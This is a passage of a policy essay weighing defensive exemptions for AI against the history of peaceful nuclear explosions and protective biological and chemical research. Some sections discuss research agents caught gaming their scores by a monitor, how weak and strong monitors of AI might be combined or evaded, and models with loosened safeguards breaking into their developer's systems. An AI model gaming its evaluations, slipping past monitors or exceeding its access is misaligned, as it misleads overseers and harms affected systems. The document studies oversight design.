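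That rate is probably a minimum, since nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a researcher more intent on high scores might be harder to catch.

### AI that does safety research

The agents in this study tried to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and proposed a training method. After a monitor approved its code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

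The scoring rule made it hard to succeed by fixing only part of the problem. If an untrained model scores b on a test and the trained one scores s, with 1 as the maximum, training has closed this share of the gap:

(s − b) ÷ (1 − b)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap between 0.4 and 1. Each agent's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests. An agent that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score ∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 0), or zero, while an ordinary average would be 0.33.

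For all ten kinds of misbehavior, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the AI agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety took up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten kinds. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants received $150 an hour.

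Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But for a company that wants more safety research done, being able to make many cheap attempts is itself an advantage.

A system of agents that searches for training methods to make a model less deceptive could presumably find methods to make it more deceptive if somebody reversed the score. Work on cleaner civil nuclear explosives raised the same problem. A company that publishes such a system helps other safety researchers but also gives people with worse aims a starting point.

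For now, the agents' success depends on having a good test. Much safety research lacks one, and somebody has to judge which projects are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make that judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose reviewers felt confident.

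Other researchers would pick the preferred proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even Fable 5's result may be partly luck. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

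*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness with a different method. It gave six models research published up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with papers that people published in 2026. The models often chose the same problems as human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who rated proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were not good ideas that people had overlooked.

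A company can therefore already delegate a safety problem to AI if there is a reliable test for it, but probably still needs people to choose the problems and design the tests. Similarly, in other uses, an AI monitor that works well on violations somebody has described in advance may do much worse on a new kind.

### AI that helps inspectors

Daley imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A joint body would compare records of chip use with inventories of chips and ask for access to a site if the two did not match. AI could search these records much faster than people could.

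But better analysis of compliance data also improves spying. Daley points out that an analyst could combine compliance records with power consumption, satellite images, hiring and scientific publications to work out when a rival will finish its next model. The inspected country also has to consider what more capable AI might later find in data the inspectors have kept, so it might accept today's analysis but still refuse to hand over records that a rival could study for ten years.

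Seismic monitoring has this problem to a much smaller degree. The test ban's network also records much that is unrelated to nuclear tests, but the CTBTO lists mostly harmless uses for it, such as tsunami warnings and research on whale migration. The unrelated information in a data center's records is far more sensitive.

Inspectors would also have to protect their own model. Anyone who could study it closely might learn which violations it tends to miss, much as a government could learn from decoupling research how to muffle a nuclear test. But both countries would want to check the model for sabotage before inspectors used it, perhaps on a jointly guarded computer from which neither could copy it.

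Even an honest and accurate model might not settle a dispute. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which independent experts can check against objective standards. Nothing comparable exists yet for AI, and methods for studying a model's inner workings do not provide conclusive evidence.

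Seismologists in Beijing and Washington can examine the same seismic wave from Lop Nor. But if an AI system concluded that a data center had hidden a training run, and nobody could follow its reasoning, the accused government would deny it. The system would be more useful if it pointed inspectors to discrepancies that people could check for themselves, such as records listing 5,000 chips as idle while the building's power use stayed high.

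Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgments. Opponents of a complete test ban could stress the assumptions that made decoupling look easy, while supporters could stress how hard it would be to carry out. AI could reduce such doubts, but it could also produce long lists of imaginable ways to cheat, which opponents could cite against an agreement.

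### Strong monitors and narrow ones

Developers can argue that they need strong models to monitor other strong models. Anthropic warns that if models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, it could become very difficult to tell whether the models are doing what their makers intend. A weak monitor might not be able to follow the code either. By this reasoning, the company that builds the most capable agent also needs a monitor that is about as capable.

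Such a monitor is itself a strong model with access to sensitive systems, so somebody has to monitor it too. Anyone who stole it would also gain a powerful general tool. If every new model justified building another to monitor it, the argument would support building stronger models indefinitely.

Some evidence suggests that a weaker model can help control a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the early Opus model's score on an automated behavior audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

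But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general ability. The experiment also tested training, a different task from catching a model as it misbehaves. A much weaker monitor might fail at either. The difference between Sterling and Azgir shows that a result from a small experiment may not hold for a larger one under different conditions.

Narrow monitors avoid some of these problems. A program that only adds up chip use and reports whether the total exceeds a limit cannot write an exploit, and it reveals little if someone steals it. Similarly, a seismograph can detect a nuclear explosion without containing anything useful to a bomb designer. But a narrow monitor finds only what its makers thought to look for.

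A company can combine the two. In the earlier example, a weak monitor would check all million actions, and a strong model would receive only the 10,000 or so that the weak one had flagged, about 1 percent of the records. The company could also prevent the strong model from changing anything. But the strong model would never check the harmful actions that the weak one missed, so staff would also need to give it a random sample of unflagged records.

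This arrangement seems better than giving the strongest available model access to everything, at least for routine work. It also weakens the case for building a new model as a monitor. That case hardly matters while companies are free to build strong models, because they can use the ones they already sell. It would matter a lot under a ban or cap on stronger models, when an exemption for monitoring might be the only legal way to build one. Civil nuclear explosions would have appealed to weapon designers for the same reason under a complete test ban.

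American officials faced a version of this question at the June 1960 meeting. The scientists who planned Project Vela had chosen 12 nuclear explosions as a desirable number, because nobody had asked them for the minimum. Herter asked how few would be enough, and the president's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, asked whether the program could do without the very small ones.

A regulator could ask a similar question of an AI company that wants an exemption to build a stronger monitor. The company would have to name a violation that existing models fail to detect, show by experiment that greater ability would help, and explain why a narrower tool could not detect it.

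## How exemptions were defended and closed

A regulator who asks a company such questions also has to judge whether the company is sincere. Governments had the same difficulty with civil nuclear explosions. Between 1958 and 1996, the United States, the Soviet Union and China each wanted these explosions exempted from a test ban, and each eventually dropped that demand.

### The charge of a cover

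In November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, Andrei Vishinsky, said that his country was using atomic energy for "blowing up mountains, changing the course of rivers" and irrigating deserts, and not to stockpile bombs. The Soviet Union would not have a civil program for another 15 years. According to Nordyke, Vasiliy Emelyanov called Plowshare a cover for weapon testing in 1958 and told reporters that the American explosions served "only political ends". He also had to disavow what Soviet politicians and engineers had said earlier.

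Emelyanov's charge was plausible, though he had an obvious interest in making it. Plowshare's ideas came largely from the weapons laboratories, and the weapon physicist Edward Teller opposed any test ban.

American officials' private statements in 1960 fit less well with the charge that Plowshare was only a pretext. John McCone worried about revealing the advanced "Ditch-digger". He probably would not have worried if he had wanted Plowshare only as a pretext, since a pretext does not need good devices. Eisenhower's science advisers treated the civil program as a danger to the test ban.

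Officials may also have hoped that canals and harbors would make the public more tolerant of weapon tests. Nordyke notes that a French monograph of 1956 on possible uses of nuclear explosions, such as building dams and melting glaciers, raised public hopes of some benefit from the tests in Nevada and the Pacific. It is unclear how much officials valued Plowshare as good publicity for testing, because public hopes don't show official motives and the 1960 discussions dealt with secrecy and evasion.

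### The clause that fell out in 1963

At the July 1963 talks in Moscow on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the American draft allowed civil explosions even in the air, in space and under water. Each explosion would have needed the agreement of all the parties and would have had to follow rules in an annex that nobody had yet written. The Soviet side objected, and the Americans dropped the clause.

Underground explosions remained legal unless they caused "radioactive debris to be present" outside the country that conducted them. The treaty, read literally, forbade a cratering explosion in Nevada if any trace of its debris drifted into Mexico.

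The Atomic Energy Commission read the ban more narrowly. It considered a crater explosion legal if too little debris crossed the border for anyone on the other side to show that it came from a recent test in the United States. Every American crater explosion after 1963 relied on this reading.

Under this reading, the legal limit depended on the neighbors' instruments, so a better detector in Mexico could have made an explosion illegal without making it more harmful. The Soviet Union ran into the same problem with its canal toward the Caspian Sea. The Russian text of the treaty was more permissive than the English one, though probably not enough for a canal. In technical meetings with the United States between 1969 and 1976, the Soviet Union tried to replace the detection standard with one based on radiation safety, which would have allowed much larger projects, but the meetings settled nothing.

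The commission was also interpreting a rule that restricted its own program. An AI developer would have the same conflict of interest if it could decide which of its own work counted as defensive. For example, a developer could interpret a rule against releasing models that "can write working exploits" as covering only models from which its own testers had obtained such exploits, and then test its models only lightly.

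### Positions that followed programs

By 1973 the two governments had changed places. The table sets each side's position beside the state of its civil program.

| Talks | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–62 | New program; wants civil explosions allowed | No program; opposes them, then sets conditions that would give it a veto |
| 1963 | Active program; proposes an exemption | No program; rejects the exemption |
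| 1973–74 | Fading program; wants the same limit for civil explosions and weapon tests | Growing program; wants an exemption or a higher limit |
| 1977 | Program ending; refuses any separate arrangement | Large program; asks for an arrangement, then accepts a moratorium |
| 1994–96 | No program; wants a complete ban | No program; accepts a complete ban without arguing for it |

The technical objection to civil nuclear explosions hardly changed between 1959 and 1977, since a canal explosion could teach a weapon designer as much at the end of that period as at the start. But the government with something to lose was no longer the same one. Neither side's appeals to principle therefore deserve much weight on their own, although neither side was necessarily lying. A government with a program knows more about its benefits and is likely to believe in them. The same caution applies to an AI company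 that sells security tools and asks for an exemption, and to a rival that has no such tools and objects.

### Brezhnev's moratorium

In the 1977 talks on a complete test ban, peaceful nuclear explosions quickly became one of the main obstacles. On November 2 Leonid Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would accept a moratorium on them for as long as the treaty lasted. Soon afterwards Andronik Petros'yants took over the Soviet delegation from his subordinate Igor Morokhov, who had argued for peaceful explosions since the early 1970s. A moratorium was easier for the Soviet Union to accept than a permanent ban because it did not require saying that the Soviet program had been a mistake.

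Brezhnev's announcement also did not bind the Soviet Union until there was a treaty. The talks stalled over other issues, and the Reagan administration abandoned them in 1981. By Nordyke's numbering, 56 of the 122 Soviet civil explosions took place before the announcement and 66 after it. The Soviet Union broke no promise by continuing, because the treaty was never concluded.

An AI company makes a similar promise when it offers to stop some line of work once its rivals agree to do the same. The offer may help bring about an agreement, but no company has to stop the work until one is reached.

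### China's demand and Article VIII

China had shown no interest in civil explosions before the final test ban talks opened in 1994, but then demanded that the treaty permit them. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that a populous country short of energy and minerals "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology", according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the talks by a campaigner who reported on them from Geneva. A Chinese general conceded that the American and Soviet programs had ended with few economic benefits, but said this was no reason to ban the technology.

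China proposed allowing only the five recognized nuclear powers to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, under strict international monitoring. India then proposed adding any party that had already conducted one, which would have included India. Johnson thinks India wanted both to be recognized as a nuclear power and to make trouble for China. Pakistan, though close to China, opposed any exemption because India might benefit from it.

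In February 1996, Iran and Russia each suggested a compromise. Iran's would have let a conference of the treaty's parties approve a civil explosion in exceptional circumstances by a four-fifths vote. Russia informally circulated an idea from the 1977–80 talks, a moratorium on civil explosions until someone could carry them out without any military benefit. Several governments that opposed civil explosions liked these ideas because they expected that nobody would ever meet the conditions.

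Campaigners persuaded most of them otherwise. A country that wanted to meet the conditions would need scientists to work on the problem, so the clause could justify keeping a weapon design team at work for years without an explosion. The campaigners warned that the clause might be "a life-saver for the nuclear weapon laboratories". Their argument matters for AI because an exemption can support a research program even if nobody ever grants a request under it.

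The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, left an exemption for civil explosions out of the draft treaty he presented at the end of May. Sha softened his position in a speech on June 6, which a United Nations press release (1996) summarizes. He accepted a "temporary ban" if a later conference to review the treaty could consider lifting it. He also conceded that civil explosions were hard to tell from military ones, but thought the problem could be overcome.

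Two days later China tested a nuclear weapon. Most of the speakers in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996) regretted the test, and some also welcomed the concession. Japan called a ban on civil explosions "almost consensus". Canada did not want the treaty to mention civil explosions, because a mention would give the idea "renewed and updated formal recognition despite 30 years of experience". It suggested that China record its view in a separate statement instead.

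China wanted more than a statement, and on June 18 it proposed that review conferences take up the question automatically. Canada, despite its objections, then worked with China on a weaker text, which Ramaker put into the draft of June 28 as part of Article VIII. If any party asks, a review conference "shall consider the possibility of permitting" underground civil explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it can recommend an amendment that "shall preclude any military benefits". A separate conference must then adopt the amendment, again by consensus.

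Under Iran's proposal, 144 of the treaty's current 179 parties could have permitted a civil explosion over the objections of the other 35. Under Article VIII, a single government has two opportunities to block one. Johnson concludes that the wording let China believe that civil explosions might still be allowed, while everyone else could be confident that they would not be.

Many delegates had assumed from the start that China was using civil explosions as a bargaining chip, though some began to doubt this as Beijing used up more and more prestige defending them. A summary of *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, published by a Stanford University research center, supports the original assumption. It names two issues on which China held firm late in the talks, and civil explosions are not one of them: possible abuse of on-site inspections, and the demand that every country able to test must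 join before the treaty took effect. In his June 6 speech, Sha gave way on civil explosions and pressed both of these points.

China secured the requirement that all these countries join, which is why the treaty is still not in force. Nine of them, including China, have yet to ratify it, the same number as at the end of 2008. Negotiators expected a review conference after about ten years, but none can meet until the treaty takes effect, so nobody has used the clause that China bargained for. No country has set off a civil explosion since the negotiations.

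### Defense as an argument in 2026

No government yet bans training stronger AI models, so AI companies have nothing to seek an exemption from. For now, they invoke defense mainly to ask for wider access, public money and cooperation.

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that attacks using AI will become far more common within months. It asks each group to do something:

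- Every organization should treat cyber defense with the urgency of an emergency and fix its worst weaknesses.
- Security companies should help hospitals, water utilities and similar operators to install tools and check repairs.
- Governments should pay for defense where essential services cannot, expand trusted access programs faster and "impose costs on attackers".
- AI companies should provide access, training and "significant funding", and make AI agents traceable.

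The letter includes no sums, deadlines, requests for exemptions or proposed limits on new models. It also does not mention the Hugging Face intrusion, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports that OpenAI had said a day earlier that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it.

OpenAI went further in October with its policy blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The blueprint is built around the "defender's window", OpenAI's term for the head start that defenders have until similar models are widely available. OpenAI therefore wants governments to give defenders advanced AI quickly, and to require those who develop, host, sell or use AI to secure the systems they control.

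This time OpenAI does discuss Hugging Face. It adds that its models were running with reduced safeguards so that it could fully test their hacking skills, and that they also broke into parts of its own research systems. OpenAI fairly presents this as a reason for stronger industry standards. The incident is also a reason for caution about exemptions for defensive testing, because such testing caused the harm.

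The window has no obvious end, because every time a company builds a stronger model, it can say that defenders must have that model before attackers catch up. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a description of its automated security work, includes a chart in which defenders must keep pace with the frontier indefinitely, though the company labels the curves as illustrations and not forecasts. This reasoning is sound advice for a bank, but as a reason to build the next model, it has the same flaw as the case for ever stronger monitors.

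Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), draws a different conclusion from some of the same dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he lists cyberattacks among the risks and writes that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that protection can catch up. The two positions are compatible, since a government could get existing models to defenders quickly while slowing the arrival of new ones. OpenAI's blueprint also names pacing as one of its three aims, with detailed proposals to follow.

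### Whether an AI exemption could close the same way

Peaceful nuclear explosions were easy to give up partly because they had achieved so little. AI that finds software flaws has already done more for ordinary users, even though most of its reports to open-source projects remain unpatched. A country that gave up nuclear excavation only went without a canal, but a hospital that gives up defensive AI may lose its patients' records to a criminal who still uses AI.

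The exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions also closed partly because engineers could do most of the same work by ordinary means. Older security tools are a poorer substitute for AI, as the flaw they missed in FFmpeg shows. But an existing model may be a good substitute for a new one. The August letter itself advises organizations to use "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and to keep the strongest for the hardest problems. If the signatories are right, most defensive work could continue under a limit on new models, and a company could justify training a stronger one only by the hardest problems.

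The nuclear programs had also lost their sponsors, while defensive AI is gaining them. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for essential services. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO's security work with the company's models has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month. An alliance that depends this heavily on a tool will not readily accept a treaty that bans it.

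A review clause is the easiest part to copy. A government that had argued for unlimited defensive models could accept a temporary limit more easily than a permanent one. China could wait ten years or more for a review because it had no pressing need for peaceful nuclear explosions, but an operator facing new attacks every month would need faster changes. The operator would probably ignore a rule if any one government could block changes to it. Governments in an AI agreement might instead review its limits once or twice a year and change them by a large majority vote.

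Together, these conditions make a complete ban on AI for cyber defense very unlikely. A narrower restriction looks more feasible. Governments could let defenders keep existing models but refuse to exempt the training of more dangerous ones, at least until somebody shows that the existing models are not enough.

### Who would decide

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that comes close to this narrower closure. The treaty would leave existing models in use, including for defense, and would limit new ones regardless of purpose. A company that wanted to train a model for water utilities with 5 × 10²³ operations would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. With ten times as many operations, the same project would fall under the treaty's general prohibition.

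International supervisors would therefore decide about the smaller model before training began. This would keep the developer from doing as the Atomic Energy Commission did and interpreting the rules in its own favor. But it could also let supervisors from a rival country learn of the project or delay it.

Westover and Sheffield's compute cap depends on purpose because it would not count some safety work. If companies sorted the work themselves, they would have a reason to label as much of it as possible as safety. Auditors could sort it instead, but they would need to understand the research almost as well as the people doing it.

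Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would regulate what a company does with a model after training. It proposes required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement ("RSI"), in which AI systems build ever better successors.

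A waiting period of this kind hardly needs an exemption for defense, because it would restrict only the use of the new model in AI development. The company could use the model to repair hospital software on the first day. Some work would still be hard to classify. If the model spent those 60 days looking for security flaws in the company's own training code, it might also make the code faster, and the company could describe all of this work as defense. The evaluators inside the company would be in the best position to notice this.

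OpenAI's earlier plan for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the US government's main institution for frontier AI safety. An agency that tests models for many companies could compare one developer's request with what other models can already do. It would be less suited to judging requests from American intelligence services, which are also part of the government and may want the same models for attack.

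### Telling a sincere request from a pretext

Whoever decides will want some evidence of the applicant's motives. The nuclear history suggests three things to look for, all of which cost an honest applicant less than someone with another aim:

- **Earlier spending.** Did the applicant put money and people into the protective work before it needed the argument?
- **Acceptance of limits.** Will it accept conditions that would spoil a hidden purpose but leave the stated one intact?
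- **Published results.** Does it report what the work achieved, including failures, in a form that outsiders can check?

These signs differ in strength. If sincere and insincere applicants are equally common at first, and an applicant shows some sign, the chance that it is sincere is

s ÷ (s + d)

where s is the share of sincere applicants who would show the sign and d is the share of insincere ones. Publishing results is fairly cheap, so assume that 90 percent of sincere applicants and 60 percent of the others would do it. The chance of sincerity then rises from 50 to 60 percent. Suppose that 70 percent of sincere applicants would accept a painful limit but only 10 percent of the others. Acceptance would raise the chance to about 88 percent. The numbers are invented, but a sign is clearly worth more when it is hard to fake.

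The table applies the tests to both nuclear superpowers, China, and the two AI companies most active in the debate. The judgments are inferences from the record.

| Applicant | Earlier spending | Acceptance of limits | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1958–63 | Some: a program from 1957, but no field explosion until 1961 | Fairly good: offered old or opened devices, but later read the debris rule in its own favor | Good: presented results in Geneva and invited foreign observers |
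| Soviet Union, 1973–77 | Strong: 56 explosions by November 1977 | Mixed: sought an exemption first, then accepted a yield limit and observers | Poor: a secret program with few technical results |
| China, 1994–96 | None known | Mixed: offered monitoring, but accepted a ban only at the end | None, since it had done no work |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Some: free repairs for open-source projects by June | Some: supports outside evaluation and security requirements | Mixed: reports many fixes that outsiders cannot confirm |
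| Anthropic, 2026 | Some: shared Mythos Preview with defenders from April | Fairly good: asks for slower progress and a lower compute threshold | Fairly good: a public ledger, with most details still hidden |

China looks the least sincere in its defense of peaceful nuclear explosions, and most likely wanted something to trade. The Soviet Union was evidently sincere about most of its program, since few governments would stage dozens of explosions in oil and gas fields for show. But Soviet secrecy left foreigners little way of knowing this at the time, and the seven unexplained explosions at Azgir still cast doubt on part of the program.

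OpenAI published an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), in April, well before the open letter, but it announced its largest commitment, $1 billion, on September 3, a week after the letter. The money shows that OpenAI was willing to follow its own advice, not that it had already been spending on this scale. Much of it will take the form of cheaper access to OpenAI's products, which may be exactly what a water utility needs, but this costs the company less than cash would and wins it customers.

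OpenAI's published results are similarly useful but incomplete. In a recent security drive, more than 250 people used its newest models to find and fix flaws in the company's own systems. The company reports how many urgent repairs its staff marked as finished, but warns that these repairs were not necessarily independently verified. A regulator could ask for such verification before giving the figures much weight.

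Accepting limits is in principle the strongest sign, but its strength depends on whom the limits hurt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favor it.

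Anthropic's request for a lower compute threshold is better evidence, because the company expects the change to affect it more than most others. Limits that outsiders enforce are also better evidence than promises. Evaluators who work inside a company can report what they find, though the redactions in METR's study show that the company can still control what others learn.

The tests also apply to opponents of an exemption. The Soviet demand for equal numbers of explosions in 1959 and the American refusal of any separate arrangement in 1977 required almost no sacrifice from either government. A government would fail the same test if it asked companies to stop searching for weaknesses in encryption while its own code-breakers carried on. Supporters of a limit on defensive AI could show good faith by accepting it for their own intelligence agencies and by paying people to check and install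 patches.

An exemption can be dangerous even when the applicant is sincere. Nordyke's objection to civil explosions under a complete ban applied to honest designers too. Article VIII evidently reflects the same concern, since it requires any future amendment to rule out military benefits, whatever the applicant's intentions. Similarly, if an honest company trained a stronger model to protect hospitals, a thief could steal the model or a later management could sell it for other uses. A regulator would have to ask what the company could do with the model after the hospitals were safe, and who could stop it.

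## Whether other treaties are closer precedents

Governments closed the exemption for civil nuclear explosions, but other agreements still allow protective work with dangerous tools. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons permit research into defenses, and an export-control arrangement addresses hacking software. Any of these could be a better guide to defensive AI, especially since many writers doubt that we can learn much about AI from nuclear history.

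### Objections to nuclear analogies

A common objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear technology is not. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. The objection is even stronger for peaceful nuclear explosions, since all 13 Soviet applications required an underground explosion.

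Private companies also lead AI development. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count 51 notable models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built. Governments made and fired every civil nuclear explosive, even when gas companies shared the cost, so a treaty between governments bound the people doing the work. An AI treaty would have to bind companies through national laws.

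Nuclear explosives also differ from AI in requiring plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI Frontiers finds no AI input that governments can withhold as effectively. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved many of them to China. AI models can be copied as well, and once a company has released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a sharp line between civil and military programs. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium and without anyone extracting plutonium from its spent fuel. The United States therefore has agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. But this objection applies to reactors. Civil nuclear explosives had no such line, so they were more like AI in this respect.

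Another objection in AI Frontiers is also weaker when AI is compared with civil explosions. The objection is that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This account of nuclear weapons fits India in 1974 well. But the United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads, and each worried that the other would use civil explosions to improve its weapons somewhat. AI companies and governments have similar worries about each other's next model.

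So three of the five objections hold, and all three suggest that AI will be harder to control than civil explosives were. They are good reasons not to copy the nuclear rules, but the history can still be useful. Hatz found that the 43 works in the review often used nuclear history in ways that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. They drew on it for concepts to describe rivalry, warnings about what had failed, and examples of ambitious proposals that governments had once taken seriously. Hatz also notes that events happened only once, so nobody can know what would have happened under other rules.

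Comparing several agreements partly makes up for this. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five sets of security agreements, including the three below, but does not concentrate on exemptions for defense.

### Germs for protective purposes

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, allows countries to make or keep biological agents only if "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the kind and the amount. A separate paragraph of the article bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The convention sets no numerical limit on amounts and does not mention research.

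Enemark explains in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* why defensive research is hard to distinguish from weapons research. To develop a defense against a germ, scientists may need to know how it infects people, resists drugs and spreads through the air, and a weapon maker needs to know the same things. In 2004 an official at a new American biodefense center summarized its work on assessing threats as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". The same list could describe a weapons program. Attack and defense also share most of their steps in work on software flaws.

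The best-known dispute concerns Project Clear Vision, in which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a model of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested from 1997 to 2000. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (2001), reports that the agency feared the bomblet was for sale and had tried to buy one before having the model built. The testers filled the model with harmless substitutes and studied how well it spread them. According to intelligence officials, the model had no fuse.

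Some government lawyers considered Clear Vision legal because its purpose was defensive, while other officials replied that a bomb was a bomb. Enemark sides with the second group because the convention's paragraph on delivery equipment covers what an object is designed to do, whatever its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, the lead American negotiator of the convention, said the negotiators had never meant to allow delivery devices for defense, since a country could then have built every part of a weapon. Almost everything the public knows about the project comes from three journalists, so the legal argument relies on limited evidence.

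Another project was more like writing an exploit to find out whether a suspected software flaw is real. Russian scientists had published work on an anthrax strain that could defeat their country's standard vaccine. The United States asked for a sample, did not get one, and planned to make the strain itself to test the American vaccine. Enemark thinks the project was probably legal, because the threat was known and the plan called for no more than a gram.

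The New York Times revealed these projects in September 2001, weeks after the United States had rejected an inspection protocol for the convention. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied any connection between the two but said the protocol would "make it very hard to do biodefense". A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to describe questionable work as biodefense. The United States was more suspicious of other countries' research, and in 2005 the State Department cited published Chinese studies of airborne germs in a report accusing China of keeping parts of a weapons program.

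The convention still has no standing inspections. Countries are supposed to report their biodefense programs and high-risk laboratories each year, but nobody checks the reports. The Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, ran a secret weapons program from 1973 to 1991 that Wasil and colleagues say had more than 50,000 staff. Other countries learned its scale from two defectors.

Negotiators are still working on the problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after an August session they had five days left to finish recommendations on seven topics, including verification, for a 2027 conference.

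AI may help verify compliance. Fluegel (2025) recounts that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would help enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system". The proposal gave few details, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* reports that no official text of the prepared remarks could be found. An AI monitor would also need laboratory records, which a country that refuses inspectors has little reason to hand over.

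### Chemicals by the kilogram

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also permits protective work but limits it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority CWC, describes the second condition as an objective test that guards against abuse of the first.

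The tightest rules cover chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets these limits for each country:

- **Total:** no more than 1 tonne at any time, and no more than 1 tonne acquired in a year.
- **Main site:** one small facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 liters and no more than 500 liters in all, leaving out the smallest vessels.
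- **Second protective site:** one, making up to 10 kg a year.
- **Reports:** a technical description 180 days before a new site opens, then a forecast and an account of every year's production.
- **Checks:** visits by inspectors, and instruments that stay at the site.

Suppose a government runs 1,000 tests of gas-mask filters a year, using 2 grams of sarin in each. It needs 2 kg a year, which the second site could make. If it made 800 kg at the main site instead, it would still be under the one-tonne limit but would have 400 times as much as the tests require. Inspectors could object to that without knowing what any official intended. The limits on vessels presumably help by restricting how much a site could make between visits.

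The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts protective work more than medical work. A hospital laboratory may make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year without declaring it, but a laboratory working on protection may not. The OPCW's *Ensuring Preparedness* explains that countries must also report on their protective programs every year because the knowledge and equipment could help spread chemical weapons. AI companies do nearly the opposite when they relax their filters for defenders, although they also monitor those defenders.

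Many governments do not submit the reports. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) shows that 69 of the 193 member countries reported on their protective programs in 2025, and 17 of the 69 said they had none. Inspections of production sites are a separate and stronger check. Any member can also request a short-notice inspection in another member country, and that country cannot refuse.

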